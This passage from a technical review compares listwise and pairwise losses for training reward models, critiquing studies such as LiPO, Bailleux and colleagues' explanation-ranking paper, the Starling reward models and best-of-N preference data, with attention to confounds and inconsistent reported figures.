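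The same study includes baselines that train one model for all four criteria. LiPO ordered 63.3% of pairs correctly, and Direct Preference Optimization, which uses the Bradley–Terry loss, ordered 58.2% correctly. On a second dataset that contained only pairs, LiPO scored 57.1% and Direct Preference Optimization 57.7%, as expected if LiPO's advantage came from using the lists. But the Direct Preference Optimization scores for the four criteria average 60.4%, not 58.2%, which would reduce LiPO's lead from 5.1 points to 2.9. LiPO also weights pairs by their effect on NDCG, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Plackett–Luce loss.

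### Scoring explanations

Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues make the strongest published claim for a listwise loss in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards* (Findings of the ACL, 2026). They trained reward models to score explanations of why one sentence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another.

Each training list had five explanations of decreasing quality. In the main dataset, a person wrote the best one and templates produced the other four, which ranged from a slightly vague explanation, to one that named the wrong relationship, to nonsense about penguin migration. A program gave each explanation a grade between 0 and 1, drawn at random from a range for its quality level and then adjusted for features such as length. The ranges overlapped, so a worse explanation could get a higher grade than a better one.

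The table gives results for DeBERTa-v3, a language model with 184 million parameters. RankNet is pairwise splitting under its search-engine name.

| Loss | NDCG | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the grades | 0.789 | 0.512 |
| RankNet | 0.856 | 0.682 |
| ApproxNDCG | 0.874 | 0.721 |
| ListNet | 0.912 | 0.798 |

Bailleux and colleagues conclude in their abstract that listwise losses are best when the quality levels are well separated, while pairwise losses are "more robust to noisy natural annotations". Their results don't support the claim about pairwise losses. ListNet beat RankNet on all four of their datasets, by 0.078 in Kendall's τ on three and 0.077 on the fourth, or about 4 percentage points more pairs in the right order.

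ListNet's lead also partly reflects a difference in labels, because ListNet uses the grades while RankNet uses only their order. In three of the graded datasets, between 54% and 78% of lists had at least one explanation graded above a better one. If a wrong-label explanation gets 0.41 and a merely thin one gets 0.40, RankNet trains on the pair as it would if the gap were large, while ListNet treats the two as nearly equal. The experiment suggests that grades help when the order is noisy, but it doesn't show that a listwise loss would learn more from an annotator's ranking, which has no grades. Pairwise splitting could use the grades too, for instance by giving close pairs less weight.

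The numbers also have problems. The published scores for regression, RankNet and ApproxNDCG are identical to three decimal places for DeBERTa-v3 and for another model, RoBERTa-base, which is very unlikely for separate training runs. RoBERTa-base with ListNet has an NDCG of 0.996 in the main results and 0.891 in the appendix. The training losses don't fit the published formulas either. With five grades between 0 and 1, ListNet's cross-entropy can't fall below about 1.5 even for a perfect model, but the reported loss ends near 0.13.

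Bailleux and colleagues emphasise a different advantage of ListNet, that it spreads its scores out. The ratio of the standard deviation of the model's scores to that of the grades is 0.85 for ListNet, 0.34 for RankNet and 0.09 for regression. They conclude that regression squeezes scores together. But regression loss is lowest when the scores equal the grades, and a model that has fitted its training data properly should have a ratio close to its correlation with the grades, which is about 0.5 here. The much lower ratio suggests that the regression model was badly undertrained, perhaps because every loss used the same learning rate. The RankNet figure is just as odd. Its scores for a whole list span 0.43 on average, so the model would predict that the best explanation beats nonsense only about 61% of the time.

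*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) notes that training on pairs beat regression in work on mathematical reasoning and speech quality, while in one set of ranking experiments the better method depended on the type of model.

The spread of the scores also affects the reinforcement learning results. Bailleux and colleagues used their reward models to train GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019, to write explanations:

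| Reward model's loss | Steps until training converged | Quality out of 5 | Explanations with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Never converged | 2.9 | 34% |
| Bradley–Terry | 3,200 | 3.2 | 18% |
| ListNet | 1,000 | 4.1 | 9% |

All the runs used the same penalty for moving away from the starting model. If they used unscaled scores, ListNet's rewards were much larger relative to that penalty than the others, so its policy could move further from the starting model. Rescaling the scores first, as Ziegler and colleagues did, would have prevented this. Without rescaling, multiplying the Bradley–Terry scores by a constant might have had much the same effect as switching to ListNet.

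### Starling's reward models

The best-known reward models trained with the full Plackett–Luce loss are the two from the Starling project. *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, from 2023, started from Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and its successor started from the 34-billion-parameter Yi-34B-Chat. Both were trained on Nectar's lists of seven responses, using the estimator that Zhu and colleagues had analysed in theory. Some of the same researchers built the models.

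Zhu, Frick and colleagues, in *Starling-RM-34B*, report how often each model gave the better response a higher score, using up to 1,000 prompts per test:

| Test | 7B model | 34B model |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes between chatbots | 76.2% | 80.7% |
| True answers over false ones | 68.4% | 71.2% |
| Safe answers over unsafe ones | 76.7% | 78.2% |

These figures show that the loss works in practice on nearly 200,000 long rankings. Zhu, Frick and colleagues report no model trained on Nectar's pairs, so the figures don't show whether the loss works better than splitting. Comparing the two Starling models doesn't answer that question either, since they use the same loss and differ in size and base model. Their developers also warn that the larger model probably shares GPT-4's preferences, including its preference for longer responses, because GPT-4 ranked the training data. A model trained with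 any other loss that fits those rankings well would have the same bias.

When Ai2 launched *RewardBench*, the first public leaderboard for reward models, in 2024, Starling's 34B model ranked first and its 7B model fourth. Ai2 noted in its announcement that the 34B model's loss uses more than pairwise preferences. Second and third place went to language models trained with Direct Preference Optimization, which Ai2 scored as if they were reward models. They differed from Starling in base model, training data and purpose as well as in loss, so the ranking doesn't show which of these put Starling ahead. Starling's training dataset, Nectar, might alone explain the lead, since few open datasets at the time had so many AI-ranked responses.

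### What more responses and better data do

Developers who move from pairs to long rankings usually change the data and the loss together. Some of the resulting gain would also appear if they trained on the same rankings with the Bradley–Terry loss.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, keep the Bradley–Terry loss and change only the number of responses. A language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the reward model trains on a single pair, the winner and one rejected response. They assume the judge always picks the response with the highest true quality.

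Write $F$ for the share of the language model's responses that are worse than a given one. That response wins if the other $N-1$ are all worse, which has probability $F^{N-1}$. If the rejected response is a separate sample from the same language model, the Bradley–Terry loss learns the logarithm of how much more often a response appears as a winner than as a reject:

$$r=(N-1)\log F+\text{constant}.$$

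If one response is better than 90% of the others ($F=0.9$) and another is exactly average ($F=0.5$), the learned gap between them is $(N-1)\log(0.9/0.5)$. This gap is 0.59 for $N=2$ and 4.1 for $N=8$, even though the responses and the loss are the same. The formula is only approximate in the more common setup, where the rejected response is one of the other $N-1$ candidates, but Pukdee and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/(N-1)$ if the rewards are bounded.

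Wider gaps make each label more informative, but when $N$ is large, nearly every winner is excellent, so few pairs compare middling responses with one another. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small one when generating responses is the main constraint. Their experiments on artificial and real preferences support this recommendation. An experiment that compared Plackett–Luce on lists of eight with Bradley–Terry on ordinary pairs would mix the effect of $N$ with the effect of the loss.

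In Li and colleagues' study, too, the number of responses mattered at least as much as the loss. Their full method adds responses written by the untrained language model to the bottom of each list, assuming they are worse than the originals. Leaving them out lowered performance by 4.3 points, while splitting the lists into pairs lowered it by 3.4. The extra responses need no annotator, but in a check about 19% of them scored above at least some of the originals.

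Longer rankings did not clearly improve results in the robot study. Averaged over the three tasks and both losses, the success rate was 50% with three images, 59% with four and 51% with five. GPT-5.6 Luna may have had trouble distinguishing five similar images. The choice of images mattered much more. With one ranking of three images per round, policies opened the drawer 27% of the time when the program chose images at random and 93% of the time when it chose images from different stages of the task. That test had only three seeds, but the success rate rose on all of them.

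Better labels can improve a reward model even when the loss and list length stay the same. For example, *ResponseRank* gained from sorting comparisons by annotator agreement, but not from sorting them by response time.

### What developers use now

Developers have mostly stayed with Bradley–Terry. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert calls it the traditional loss and writes that the many modifications "have not solidified into a single best practice". His example of a K-wise loss is still Starling.

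Experience with another change to the loss may explain some of this caution. Meta's Llama 2 reward models used the Bradley–Terry loss with a margin for stronger preferences. According to Lambert, the team dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit diminished as they scaled up. The benefit of Plackett–Luce could well diminish too, because a more efficient loss matters less when there are more rankings to train on.

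Developers probably also use pairwise losses out of habit and convenience. Many preference datasets contain only one pair per prompt, which makes the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce losses identical. Even when longer lists exist, training code often reduces them to pairs. For example, UltraFeedback has four graded responses to each prompt, but the exercise in Lambert's companion code trains a Bradley–Terry model on chosen and rejected responses from it. High scores for reward models trained this way are weak evidence of what the same developers could have achieved with the full lists.

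Researchers still use the Plackett–Luce loss for small, interpretable reward models. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes each response by its grades on a rubric and fits a linear Plackett–Luce model to rankings of such responses. For Gemma and Qwen, two of the three language models studied, the linear model agreed with large neural reward models about as well as those reward models agreed with one another. For the third, GPT-OSS, the rank correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45. The paper includes no fit with a pairwise-split loss for comparison, although one would have been easy to add, since a linear model can be fitted to the 800 GPT-OSS rankings in seconds with either loss.
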